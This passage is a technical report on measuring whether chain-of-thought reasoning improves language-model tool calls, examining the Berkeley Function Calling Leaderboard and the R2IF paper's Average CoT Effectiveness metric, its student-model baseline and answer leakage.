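# Measuring whether chain-of-thought reasoning improves tool calls

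## Tool calls, accuracy and the effect of reasoning

A language model only produces text, so it depends on other software to look up today's weather or issue a refund. It usually uses that software through a tool call, also known as a function call. The model outputs the name of a function and values for its arguments, and a program outside the model runs the function. Many models write something else first. They might restate the request, go through the available functions, or work out what form an argument has to take. Researchers call this text chain-of-thought reasoning (CoT). Because each word a model generates depends on the words before it, the reasoning can change the call that follows.

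Researchers have to test each model and each kind of task to find out whether reasoning changes the tool call and whether the change is an improvement. Ordinary benchmark scores can't show this, because they depend only on the call. Measuring what the reasoning contributes requires running the same tasks without it and comparing the two sets of results. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "without reasoning".

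### From request to score

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the sequence. An application sends the model a request and a list of functions. The model returns a call, or several, or none. The application runs the code and sends the result back, and the model then writes its reply or makes further calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has a small worked case, in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the application offers a single function. The function's schema, the machine-readable description of what it accepts, looks like this in simplified form:

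```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "parameters": {
    "location": {
      "description": "City and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA",
      "type": "string",
      "required": true
    }
  }
}
```

The model's output is a call that fits it:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}}
```

The user never mentioned California, but the schema calls for a city and a state, so the model has to supply the state itself. Much of what reasoning could plausibly add to a tool call is this kind of conversion from the user's words to a value the function accepts. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the conversion failing on nearly the same request. The paper's baseline model, trained with reinforcement learning but without any reward for the quality of its reasoning, identified the right weather function in its reasoning text but overlooked the "City, State" format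 and the default temperature unit, and it produced an incomplete call.

Sometimes the request lacks information the call needs. Anthropic warns that if the user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude may fill in New York without checking. That call is well formed and would run without an error, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the call with an accepted answer.

That comparison is usually mechanical. On the most common benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a program parses the model's output into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and compares it with a reference. *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that this avoids the cost and variability of using another model as judge. The grading prompt in *UniACE* (2026), modelled on BFCL's standards, requires an exact match for the function name (including upper and lower case), the argument names and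 the number of calls, but ignores the order of the calls. Argument values have more leeway. When Qi (2026) scored BFCL tasks in *Brief Is Better*, a value passed if it matched any entry in a list of acceptable ones, so a bare "San Francisco" would pass only if the people who wrote the answer file had listed it.

Few evaluations of tool calls give partial credit. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for example, counts a task as correct only if the model makes every required call with the right arguments, so a model that gets two out of three calls right scores the same as one that gets none.

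When no available function fits the request, which researchers call an irrelevance case, the model should call nothing. The accepted form of refusal varies a little. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, the model should answer in plain text, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained their models to output one fixed rejection sentence and gave no credit for any other wording. None of these rules covers the reasoning, so two models that output the same JSON get the same score, even if one derived the state from the schema and the other wrote about something else.

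### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that had by then become the default test of function calling. Its single-turn part, where the model gets one request and responds once, groups tasks by how many functions are available and how many calls the request needs. The counts below come from *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of EvalScope, a software toolkit that runs the benchmark.

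| Category | Functions offered | Calls required | Non-live cases | Live cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | several | one | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | one | several | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | several | several | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | one or more, none suitable | none | 240 | 884 |

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes the non-live cases as synthetic and curated. The live cases come from real users and are noisier, with ambiguous requests and functions with nested arguments. The mix of categories also differs greatly between the two halves. Three quarters of the live calls that a model should make fall under "multiple", where the task is mainly to choose the right function. A live parallel score rests on only 16 cases, so a single case moves it by more than six percentage points, and only a very large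 effect of reasoning would be detectable.

In one irrelevance case from EvalScope, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function computes body mass index from weight and height. The accepted answer is an empty call, but a model that matches words to arguments could easily start filling in the function's arguments because "height" appears in both the request and the function.

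A model's skill at refusing can differ from its skill at calling tools. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* nearly doubled its predecessor's score on irrelevance cases but stayed weak on parallel calls. A model that refused every request would score 100% on irrelevance and zero on everything else in the table. This matters when interpreting a single overall score. The overall BFCL score that Cheng and colleagues report equals the plain average of the non-live, live and irrelevance scores, so refusal gets a third of the weight.

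Refusal now counts for much less on the official leaderboard. Version 3 already had multi-turn tasks, in which the model works through a conversation and its earlier calls affect the later ones. Version 4, which LLM Reference's *BFCL* dates to July 2025, added agentic tasks that cover web search and memory. It also changed the weights to 40% for agentic tasks, 30% for multi-turn, and 10% each for live, non-live and irrelevance. A demonstration run in EvalScope's documentation, with only ten cases per category, shows the effect on a score. Alibaba's qwen-plus got 85% on both non-live and live tasks and 95% on irrelevance, but only 52% overall, because it got about 36% on agentic tasks and 37.5% on multi-turn. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) observes more generally that a model can be close to the maximum on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn ones.

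"Accuracy on BFCL" can mean different things. Much of the detailed work on reasoning before tool calls uses the single-turn categories, which take few resources to run and can be scored exactly. According to Patil and colleagues, the best models had largely mastered these categories by 2025.

### Two numbers that can move separately

Accuracy is a share of cases:

> accuracy = (cases where the final call, or the refusal, matches the accepted answer) ÷ (all cases)

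Reasoning effectiveness is a difference between two success rates on the same cases:

> reasoning effectiveness = (success rate with the reasoning prefix) − (success rate without it)

The reasoning prefix is the text the model writes before its call. With one attempt per task, each success rate is an ordinary accuracy. Researchers can also sample several attempts per task, compute a success rate and an effectiveness for each task, and average each across tasks.

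A model that makes the right call 90% of the time both with and without reasoning has high accuracy but zero reasoning effectiveness. Another model might go from 40% to 60% with reasoning, which makes it much less accurate than the first even though reasoning adds 20 points. You can infer almost nothing about one measure from the other, except when accuracy is very high or very low. A model that succeeds 90% of the time without reasoning can gain at most 10 points from it and could lose as many as 90. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use under many simultaneous constraints, and no model completed more than 20% of its tasks when it had to respect every constraint. Reasoning cannot lower a score like that by much. Comparisons of effectiveness between models or benchmarks need to account for how far each score could have risen or fallen.

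A zero is also less simple than it looks. In the 90-and-90 case, out of 100 tasks, the ten failures with reasoning and the ten failures without it might be the same ten. They might equally be two separate sets, with the reasoning rescuing ten calls and spoiling ten others. Effectiveness only records the balance:

> reasoning effectiveness = (tasks rescued − tasks spoiled) ÷ (all tasks)

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), a study that includes Alibaba's Qwen3 models, compared results with thinking enabled and disabled under three styles of system prompt. Under every style, thinking almost eliminated needless calls but increased the number of necessary calls the model failed to make. That shift would look like a benefit of reasoning on a test set with many cases that need no call, and like harm on a set with few. It therefore helps to report effectiveness separately for cases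 that need a call and cases that don't, and it is better still to break errors down by type. Qi, for example, separates calls to functions that were never offered, calls to the wrong available function, wrong arguments to the right function, and output with no readable call.

Sampling error can also produce small differences in accuracy. With 200 tasks, Qi gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 51% around an accuracy of 44%, so a gap of a few points between two separate runs of that size could easily be chance. Running both conditions on the same tasks helps because it allows a paired test such as McNemar's, which Qi uses and which is based only on the tasks whose outcome differed between the conditions.

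### Choosing a no-reasoning baseline

This report has so far not defined what it means to test a model "without reasoning". There are at least four ways to set up that condition, and they don't measure the same thing.

The most direct way to get a baseline is to instruct the same model to answer without reasoning first. In Qi's zero-reasoning condition, the prompt ends with an instruction to respond immediately with a JSON function call. In the other conditions, it tells the model to think step by step up to a token limit. The model's weights and the tasks stay fixed, but the prompt changes along with the reasoning, so part of any measured effect could come from the instruction rather than the reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* found that the style of the system prompt alone shifted the balance between needless and missed calls, and not in a predictable direction.

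A developer can also prevent the model from reasoning before a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* documents a setting that forces Claude to make a call, so that the response begins with the call, with no explanation or thinking before it. According to the same page, testing has shown that this "should not reduce performance", but it gives no figures. If that is right, whatever Claude writes before a call has almost no effect on performance. But a forced call is an unusual baseline, because the model can no longer refuse or ask for a missing detail, and reasoning might help it decide when to ask. Anthropic's own guidance is that Claude Sonnet is more likely to ask for a missing argument when the prompt tells it to think first. Forcing a call also makes irrelevance cases impossible to pass, and if the developer forces one particular function, only the arguments can be scored. Several recent Claude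 models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject forced calls, though Haiku 5.5 still accepts them.

Some models have a thinking mode, which makes them produce reasoning before they answer, and switching it off gives another baseline. Ye and colleagues ran nine models both ways. This comparison is cleaner than changing the instructions, because the model, the tasks and usually the prompt stay the same. However, a model may still write some reasoning with the thinking mode off. Anthropic notes that Claude often comments on what it is about to do before it calls a tool. If a model moves its reasoning into such comments, the comparison will understate the benefit of reasoning. The comparison could also overstate the benefit if a developer put most of the training effort into the thinking mode, since the other mode may then be weak for reasons that have little to do with the missing text.

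*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with one trained without reasoning, using both as agents that operate a computer and keeping the tasks and surrounding software the same. Access to extra tools raised the reasoning model's success rate and lowered the other model's. The non-reasoning model also invented tool names 97 times, all within two tasks, while the reasoning model never invented any. This is the relevant comparison for someone choosing which model to deploy. It is weak evidence about the effect of the reasoning text, however, because the models' entire training can differ, and they may have learned different things about tools.

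The remaining option is to test the reasoning on another model. Cheng and colleagues give one model's reasoning prefix to a second model, the student, which then completes the call. They subtract the student's success rate without a prefix from its success rate with one, and average the difference over all cases to get Average CoT Effectiveness. Only the presence of the prefix varies, so changes of mode or training don't confound the comparison. However, the score measures how much the prefix helps the student, which may differ from how much it helped the model that wrote it. A weak student could gain a lot from reading reasoning that a strong model didn't need to make the right call.

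## Scoring reasoning by whether it helps a second model

Average CoT Effectiveness (ACE), which Cheng and colleagues introduced with their R2IF training method, scores reasoning as a hint for the student model. Reasoning that makes the student perform worse gets a negative score, even if the model that wrote it then made a perfect call.

### Computing the score

Each test case has a user query Q and a set of available tools T. The tested model writes its reasoning R and then makes its call. To score the reasoning, the researchers set the call aside, give the student Q and T with R as a fixed prefix, and sample five continuations. A program compares the call (or refusal) in each continuation with the accepted answer. The share of correct continuations is the student's success rate with the prefix, written v(R | Q, T). With five samples, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

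The researchers also need the student's success rate on the same case without the prefix, v_base(Q, T). This doesn't depend on which model they are testing, so they compute it in advance and store it. In this notation, the effectiveness of one prefix and the ACE over all N cases are:

> effectiveness of R = v(R | Q, T) − v_base(Q, T)
>
> ACE = (sum of the effectiveness of every prefix) ÷ N

Here is an invented example with three cases. The tested model makes the correct call in all of them.

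| Case | Tested model's call | Student without prefix | Student with prefix | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | correct | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The tested model's accuracy is 100%, but its ACE is (0.4 + 0 − 0.6) ÷ 3, or about −0.07. A case like C could happen if the model wrote in its reasoning that the weather function takes only a city name, but then wrote "San Francisco, CA" in the call. A student that followed the reasoning would usually get the argument wrong.

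Case A doesn't show that the tested model needed its own reasoning, since it might have made the same call without writing any. To find out, researchers would have to remove or alter the reasoning and see whether the tested model's call changes.

### How far the score can move

The student's baseline limits the score, so a prefix can't score lower than −v_base or higher than 1 − v_base. In case B, even the best possible reasoning would have scored zero. The student's average baseline in the example is 0.8, so ACE could have been anywhere from −0.8 to +0.2. An ACE of 0.05 would be a quarter of the possible gain for this student, but only about a twentieth for a student with an average baseline of 0.1. It would help to publish the average baseline next to every ACE score.

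The lowest ACE in the R2IF paper is −0.75, on the single-turn cases of ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. A success rate can't fall below zero, so the student must have averaged about 0.75 or more without a prefix, and perfect reasoning could have added at most about 0.25. None of the tested models got more than 57.5% of those cases right. If the same scoring rules applied to the student, it was better at the task than the models whose reasoning it was reading, so it isn't surprising that their reasoning lowered its success rate.

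Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, worked out a similar problem for mathematical reasoning. They reward each step of a solution according to how much it changes the chance that a separate model, which they call a prover, will reach the right answer:

> progress = (prover's success rate after the step) − (prover's success rate before the step)

R2IF's score has the same form, except that it treats the whole reasoning text as one step. Setlur and colleagues found that a very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any starting point and a very weak one fails from almost any, so in both cases the success rate hardly changes even when a step is useful. The best prover is somewhere in between, and it can be weaker than the model it helps improve. In one search experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter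 prover than with a prover of its own size. By this standard, a student with an average baseline of 0.75 or more is poorly suited to detecting good reasoning, although it can still detect misleading reasoning.

### The same quantity as a training reward

Cheng and colleagues also use the effectiveness of the prefix to train models. It is one of three parts of the reward in R2IF:

> reward = 3 × (1 if the format and the call are both correct, otherwise 0) + effectiveness of R + parameter-level score

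The format is correct only if the response has one block of reasoning followed by one block containing the call, and no other text.

The parameter-level score, which the paper calls the Specification-Modification-Value (SMV) reward, checks whether the reasoning explains the arguments. In the San Francisco example, the specification is the "City, State" format, the modification is adding the state, and the value is "San Francisco, CA". A language model wrote a reference specification and modification for the arguments in the training data. During training, a program compares the meaning of the trained model's explanation of each argument with these references, and gives no credit if the similarity is below a set threshold.

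Each of the three elements counts for a third of an argument's score. For the value, the program checks only that the argument is present in the call. Because it computes the SMV score only for calls that exactly match the reference, these calls get the value third almost automatically. Only the specification and modification thirds depend on the reasoning text.

For a given query, a correct call always earns more than an incorrect one. Correctness adds 3 points, while the effectiveness of the prefix and the parameter-level score can each vary by at most 1. The two reasoning terms therefore mostly rank responses that are equally right or equally wrong.

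The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of five responses to the same query and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Since v_base is the same for all five responses, it cancels out:

> (vᵢ − v_base) − average of (v − v_base) = vᵢ − average of v

GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which v_base doesn't affect either. So the student's baseline affects only the reported ACE, not training. Suppose the student succeeds 80% of the time by itself, one prefix lowers this to 60%, and the other four lower it to 20%. The first prefix has an effectiveness of −0.2, but training still favours it because it lowers the success rate least.

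Sampling from the student made each training step 11.4% slower for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.9% slower for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of the reward that uses the student, overall accuracy on BFCL fell by about four points for the Llama model and 0.3 points for the Qwen model. This is some evidence that reasoning written to help the student can also improve the tool calls of the model that wrote it, at least for the Llama model.

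Using the same student for training and evaluation makes the ACE comparison less fair, because only R2IF trains models to write reasoning that helps that student. A higher ACE for R2IF could partly reflect phrasing that suits the student. Scoring all the models again with a student that wasn't used in training would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Choosing the student

Cheng and colleagues required a student model that could produce a working tool call when it continued from a reasoning prefix and wouldn't fall into refusing requests that needed one. They tried three small models on 200 samples and measured how often each succeeded with a prefix.

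| Candidate student | Irrelevance cases | Cases that need a call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 75.00% | 53.68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.81% | 0.14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.75% | 0.73% |

The Qwen models refused almost everything, so they did very well on irrelevance cases and failed nearly all the others. A student like this can't distinguish good reasoning from bad, because v(R | Q, T) is close to zero whatever R contains. The researchers chose the Llama model because its success rate was in the middle of the range and could rise or fall.

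They then checked whether the scores depended on how they sampled from the student. In the main experiments, they set the temperature, which controls how much the samples vary, to 0.4. They raised it to 0.7, restricted sampling to the more probable words, did both at once, and separately doubled the number of continuations to ten. Individual prefixes ranked similarly under the original and alternative settings, with Spearman correlations of 0.896 to 0.944, and the sign of the score agreed in 84.5% to 90.5% of cases. A single prefix's score changed by 0.052 to 0.076 on average, and more than 90% of scores moved by no more than 0.2, which is the effect of one continuation out of five.

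These results are good enough for an average over many cases, but they also show that the score of a single prefix is not very reliable. With five samples, a student whose true success rate is 50% will score 0.2 or 0.8 almost a third of the time. Across the paper's 3,475 BFCL cases, this sampling noise in the with-prefix rates adds less than 0.01 to the uncertainty of the average.

The sampling checks can't show whether a different student would rank the tested models in the same order, because they all use the same student, and the other two candidates were unusable. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, give some reason to doubt that it would. They passed reasoning from four "sender" models to seven "receivers" on arithmetic, science and common-sense questions, and measured how often correct reasoning fixed a question that the receiver had previously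 got wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this rate varied by 50 percentage points between receivers but by only six between senders. Rankings of the senders by how much they helped were also only weakly related across receivers, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones.

Aggarwal and colleagues used only questions that all four senders had answered correctly, which probably made the senders look more alike than models of very different accuracy would. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), an older study of a different kind of explanation, found more agreement between student models. Its explanations were highlighted words that had influenced a text classifier, and the students' rankings of the highlighting methods had an average correlation of 0.65 or 0.47, depending on how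 the students learned from the highlights. Neither study involved tool calls, but both used several students, and doing the same with ACE would take fairly little effort.

The choice of a Llama student also affects comparisons between model families. Llama3.2-3B is one of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained and tested, and it may continue reasoning from Llama models more easily than reasoning from Qwen models. Comparisons between training methods applied to the same starting model don't have this problem.

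Finally, the student is a Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned with a method from *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025). The method makes a small change that breaks the logic of a piece of reasoning, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and penalises the model if its answer stays the same. Akter and colleagues found that on GSM8K, such changes altered 85.1% of originally correct answers, up from 22.4% with standard fine-tuning, while accuracy fell by less than one point.

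Training the student to follow the prefix makes sense, because a student that ignored it would give every piece of reasoning a score near zero. But this training also makes the student unusually easy to mislead. When the reasoning contains an error, an ordinary model might still use the function's schema to make the right call, whereas the student is more likely to repeat the error. ACE may therefore overstate how much a flawed prefix would harm the tool calls of other models, including the one that generated it.

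### The student's own reasoning

Cheng and colleagues describe the baseline as the student's "own ability" but don't say whether the student writes its own reasoning before making the baseline call. The meaning of ACE depends on whether it does.

If the student makes the baseline call without reasoning first, ACE compares the tested model's reasoning with no reasoning, and a negative score means that the student does better with none. But the paper's standard prompt instructs a model to reason before making the call. If the student followed that prompt for the baseline, ACE compares the tested model's reasoning with the student's own. A negative score then means only that the student does better with its own reasoning, and the tested model's reasoning could still be much better than none.

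Suppose the student succeeds on 40% of cases when it calls directly, 80% when it writes its own reasoning, and 60% when it continues from the tested model's reasoning. The ACE is +0.20 if the baseline is calling directly and −0.20 if the baseline is the student's own reasoning. Running both baselines would separate the two readings. Until someone does, a negative ACE is not enough to conclude that reasoning made tool calls worse.

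### When the reasoning already contains the call

A student can also succeed by copying the answer from the reasoning, a problem researchers call answer leakage. R2IF prompts the model to begin its reasoning by marking the name of its chosen function, and then to discuss the value of each parameter. For the weather request, complete reasoning would name the weather function and probably include "San Francisco, CA", so the student would only have to put these into JSON.

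Leakage is hard to avoid in tool calls because reasoning that works out an argument normally ends by stating it. ACE gives the same score to a prefix that derives the state from the schema as to one that only asserts the value. During training, the parameter-level reward favours the prefix with the derivation because it gives credit for explaining the format and the conversion, but ACE does not use this reward.

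If the student always copied the call from the prefix, it would succeed whenever the tested model was right and fail whenever the tested model was wrong. ACE would then equal the tested model's accuracy minus the student's average baseline, and it would give no separate information about reasoning. The published results show that the student didn't always copy, at least on ACEBench's single-turn cases. The Llama model trained with R2IF made the right call in 51% of them and had an ACE of −0.66. The student's baseline can't have been higher than 100%, so its success rate with the prefix was at most 34%. It must therefore have failed on many cases where the tested model succeeded. Copying could still explain much of the student's success.

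In *Reasoning that Travels*, a separate team (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copying matters outside tool use. They cut one model's reasoning into ten segments and gave a second model longer and longer portions of it. The second model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when the second model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct responses came only once the answer had appeared in the text. When it could continue reasoning, 88.11% came before that point. So the same reasoning can provide an answer to copy or a partial solution to build on, depending on whether the second model can continue reasoning.

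*Reasoning that Travels* also covers ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many fields, which makes them more like a tool call with several arguments. When models had to answer immediately, they first got the whole puzzle right after an average of 82.8% of the correct fields had appeared in the text, compared with only 37.7% when they could continue reasoning. Researchers could apply the same procedure to R2IF by cutting off each prefix at different points and recording which parts of the call it contained. If the student improved only after the function name and every argument had appeared, it was probably copying.

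The layout of the prefix could also help the student. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, point out that structured-output benchmarks score compliance with the required format as well as the decision itself, so a gain from a prompt isn't necessarily a gain in transferable skill. A prefix in R2IF's format might simply lead the student to structure its response correctly, whatever reasoning the prefix contains. Researchers could test this by giving the student a prefix with the right layout but no useful content.

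### Separating help from copying

Research on explanations had dealt with leakage several years earlier, though Cheng and colleagues don't cite it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) judged a model's written explanations by whether they helped a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's output, and subtracted the simulator's success without the explanation. One difference from ACE is that the simulator has to predict the first model's actual answer, right or wrong, whereas R2IF's student has to make the accepted call. An explanation that helps the simulator predict the first model's mistake therefore counts as a success for Hase and colleagues but would count as a failure in ACE.

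To detect leakage, they showed the simulator the explanation without the original question. If it could still predict the output, they classified the explanation as leaking. They then computed the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two groups equal weight:

> adjusted score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations) + ½ × (average gain for non-leaking explanations)

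The adjustment made a large difference. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted one model's output 99.97% of the time when given its explanations, but the adjusted score was only 4.34 percentage points. With another model's explanations, the simulator was right 93.72% of the time, but the adjusted score was −15.83 because the explanations that didn't leak the output tended to mislead the simulator.

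For tool calls, the equivalent is to give the student the reasoning and the function schemas but hide the user's request. The method would work poorly if almost every prefix leaked the answer, which R2IF's format makes likely. Hase and colleagues estimated that even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. On the second dataset, half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3% of cases. Pruthi and colleagues pointed out that if every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

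Their solution was to show the student explanations only during training. The student then had to predict the first model's output on new examples without explanations, so it couldn't copy the answer from them. As a check, they created fake explanations that encoded the answer in the position of the highlighted words. These didn't improve the student's predictions, while some genuine explanations did. This approach evaluates a whole collection of explanations, so it can't score the reasoning behind one particular call.

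Training rewards can also discourage leakage. Hase and colleagues tried rewarding explanations that helped the simulator and penalising those that revealed the output by themselves. In one setting this reduced leakage from 85.58% to 75.21%, but only one of the four changes in adjusted score that they measured with this method was statistically significant. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes another method, which trains models to explain known solutions to a student model. Since an explanation could get a high reward by repeating the solution, the method penalises words to which the student would assign a very low probability given only the question and the explanation so far. This discourages explanations from stating an answer without steps that lead to it. R2IF's reward has no comparable penalty.

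Researchers can also make copying useless by changing the question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the simulator reads a model's reasoning about one question and predicts the model's output on a slightly different one. With the weather function, researchers could show the student the reasoning about San Francisco and then ask it for a call about Boston. Copying "San Francisco, CA" would fail, but reasoning that explained the "City, State" format could still help.

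## Accurate models whose reasoning scored below zero

When Cheng and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct tool calls and refusals, its accuracy on BFCL rose from 52.68% to 56.74%, but its ACE fell from −0.07 to −0.22. The model got better at the task while its reasoning became less useful to the student. Several other R2IF results show the same pattern. Their interpretation depends on which test cases produced the negative scores and on the student's own success rate, which the paper doesn't report.

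### Five versions of each model

The experiments used four open models: Meta's Llama3.2-3B and the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers tested each model as released ("raw") and after four kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The other three kinds used reinforcement learning with GRPO. One used the correctness-only reward from *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025), which gives one point if the format and the call are both right and zero otherwise. Another used the reward from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025), which gives partial credit for the right function names, argument names and argument values. The third, R2IF, adds its two rewards for reasoning to a correctness reward and starts from a model that has already had SFT. The paper doesn't mention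 this warm start for the other two.

The training set had 2,500 requests, balanced across the five BFCL categories. The tests were 3,475 BFCL cases and three parts of ACEBench: basic calls ("Atom"), single-turn requests, and irrelevance cases. The overall score on each benchmark is the unweighted average of the scores on three parts.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

These are the BFCL results for Qwen2.5-3B. Reasoning length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

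| Training | Overall accuracy | Overall ACE | Non-live accuracy | Non-live ACE | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 52.68% | −0.07 | 30.50% | −0.21 | 245 |
| SFT | 51.76% | −0.08 | 31.19% | −0.12 | 377 |
| Correctness-only | 56.74% | −0.22 | 31.69% | −0.57 | 143 |
| ToolRL | 51.44% | −0.23 | 28.00% | −0.60 | 147 |
| R2IF | 57.71% | +0.02 | 31.81% | −0.11 | 278 |

R2IF beat the correctness-only reward by less than one point of overall accuracy, which could easily be sampling error. The gap in ACE was 0.24.

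The contrast is clearest in the non-live columns, where the two models were almost equally accurate, at 31.69% and 31.81%. Subtracting one ACE from the other cancels out the student's baseline, which is the same for both. The student therefore made the right call 46 percentage points more often after reading R2IF's reasoning than after reading the correctness-only model's. This result holds even if the baseline was measured badly, and it is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its reasoning is to another model.

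The correctness-only Qwen model is hardly accurate, though. Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as high "especially in Non-live and Live settings", but it got only 31.69% of Non-live cases and 39.90% of Live cases right. Its overall score looks respectable because it handled 98.62% of irrelevance cases correctly, and about half of its improvement over the raw model came from refusing more reliably.

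Llama3.2-3B is a better example of an accurate model with a low score. With ToolRL it got 68.13% of non-live cases right and had an ACE of −0.43 on them. With R2IF it got 69.44% right and had an ACE of −0.05. Its overall results on BFCL were:

| Training | Accuracy | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 37.59% | −0.20 |
| SFT | 56.41% | −0.08 |
| Correctness-only | 64.26% | −0.12 |
| ToolRL | 66.26% | −0.18 |
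| R2IF | 72.21% | +0.05 |

The paper's abstract lists a gain of up to 34.62 points over the baselines, which is R2IF's lead over the raw Llama model. Its lead over ToolRL is about six points.

The Llama results also suggest that rewarding correct calls does not always damage the reasoning. The correctness-only reward raised Llama's ACE from −0.20 to −0.12 and hardly changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's, which went from −0.14 to −0.15. Of the three models with published ACE scores, only Qwen2.5-3B got clearly worse.

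### Where the positive totals come from

Llama's +0.05 is the average of −0.05 on non-live cases, +0.07 on live cases and +0.14 on irrelevance cases. Most of it comes from the irrelevance cases, where the right action is to call no tool.

| Model and training | Non-live ACE | Live ACE | Irrelevance ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, SFT | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.2-3B, correctness-only | −0.30 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
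| Llama3.2-3B, R2IF | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness-only | −0.57 | −0.33 | +0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, R2IF | −0.11 | −0.03 | +0.18 |

Without the irrelevance cases, R2IF's average falls to +0.01 for Llama and −0.07 for Qwen2.5-3B. Weighting the three splits by number of cases, as the formula for ACE implies, would change the overall scores by about 0.01.

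Across both benchmarks, the paper gives 60 ACE scores for cases that need a call (three models, five versions of each, four splits). Fifty-nine are negative, and the exception is Llama with R2IF on live BFCL cases. On irrelevance cases, 24 of the 30 scores are positive, and five of the six negative ones belong to SFT models. SFT had made some models call tools too often. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on ACEBench's irrelevance cases, for example, fell from 90% to 44%, and reasoning that supports a needless call would naturally mislead the student.

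For Qwen2.5-3B, R2IF's reasoning was no more useful to the student than SFT's on cases that need a call. Both have an average ACE of −0.07 across the non-live and live splits, so R2IF's entire advantage over SFT comes from irrelevance cases. For the other two models, R2IF also did better than SFT on cases that need a call.

Every overall score on ACEBench was negative, ranging from −0.48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B with SFT to −0.28 for Llama with R2IF. R2IF had the best score for each model, but the student still performed much worse with R2IF's reasoning than at baseline.

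The paper also says that ACE "turns positive for 3B/7B models", but its ACE table has no rows for the 7B model, so no published score supports that part of the claim. R2IF's smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed slightly negative on BFCL at −0.03. Its accuracy was 54.39%, lower than the 56.72% it reached with the correctness-only reward.

### A baseline that is hard to believe

Qwen2.5-3B trained with the correctness-only reward scored −0.75 on ACEBench's single-turn cases, which implies a student baseline of about 75% or more. The best tested model, the 7B model trained with R2IF, got only 57.5% of those cases right.

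A rate of 75% would be remarkable for this student, a fine-tuned version of Llama3.2-3B. The raw model got 17% of these cases right. The fine-tuning method is unlikely to explain the jump by itself, because it gave slightly lower accuracy than standard fine-tuning on all three datasets where Akter and colleagues compared the two. Newer, slightly larger models also score below 75%. *ToolLoop* (2026) reports single-turn results of 59.5% to 69.5% for four 4-billion-parameter models, three of them fine-tuned for tool use.

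Cheng and colleagues don't explain this. They may have trained the student on tool calls as well, or scored it more leniently than the tested models. They may also have measured the baseline with a different prompt or on different cases from the with-prefix rate, in which case subtracting one from the other wouldn't mean much. Without published baselines, the difference between two ACE scores on the same split is safer to rely on than the sign of either score, because the baseline cancels out.

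We can learn little even from the differences between scores on the single-turn cases. All 15 scores are between −0.65 and −0.75, although the models that wrote the reasoning ranged in accuracy from 13.5% to 51%. The raw Llama model and the correctness-only one both scored −0.71, with accuracies of 17% and 47.5%. If the student's baseline was 75%, it succeeded at most 10% of the time after reading any model's reasoning. Something other than the quality of the reasoning seems to have determined the result in most of these cases.

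### Was the reasoning shallow?

Cheng and colleagues say the correctness-only Qwen model makes correct calls, but its reasoning is "shallow and lacks depth" because it relies on simple rules instead of thorough analysis.

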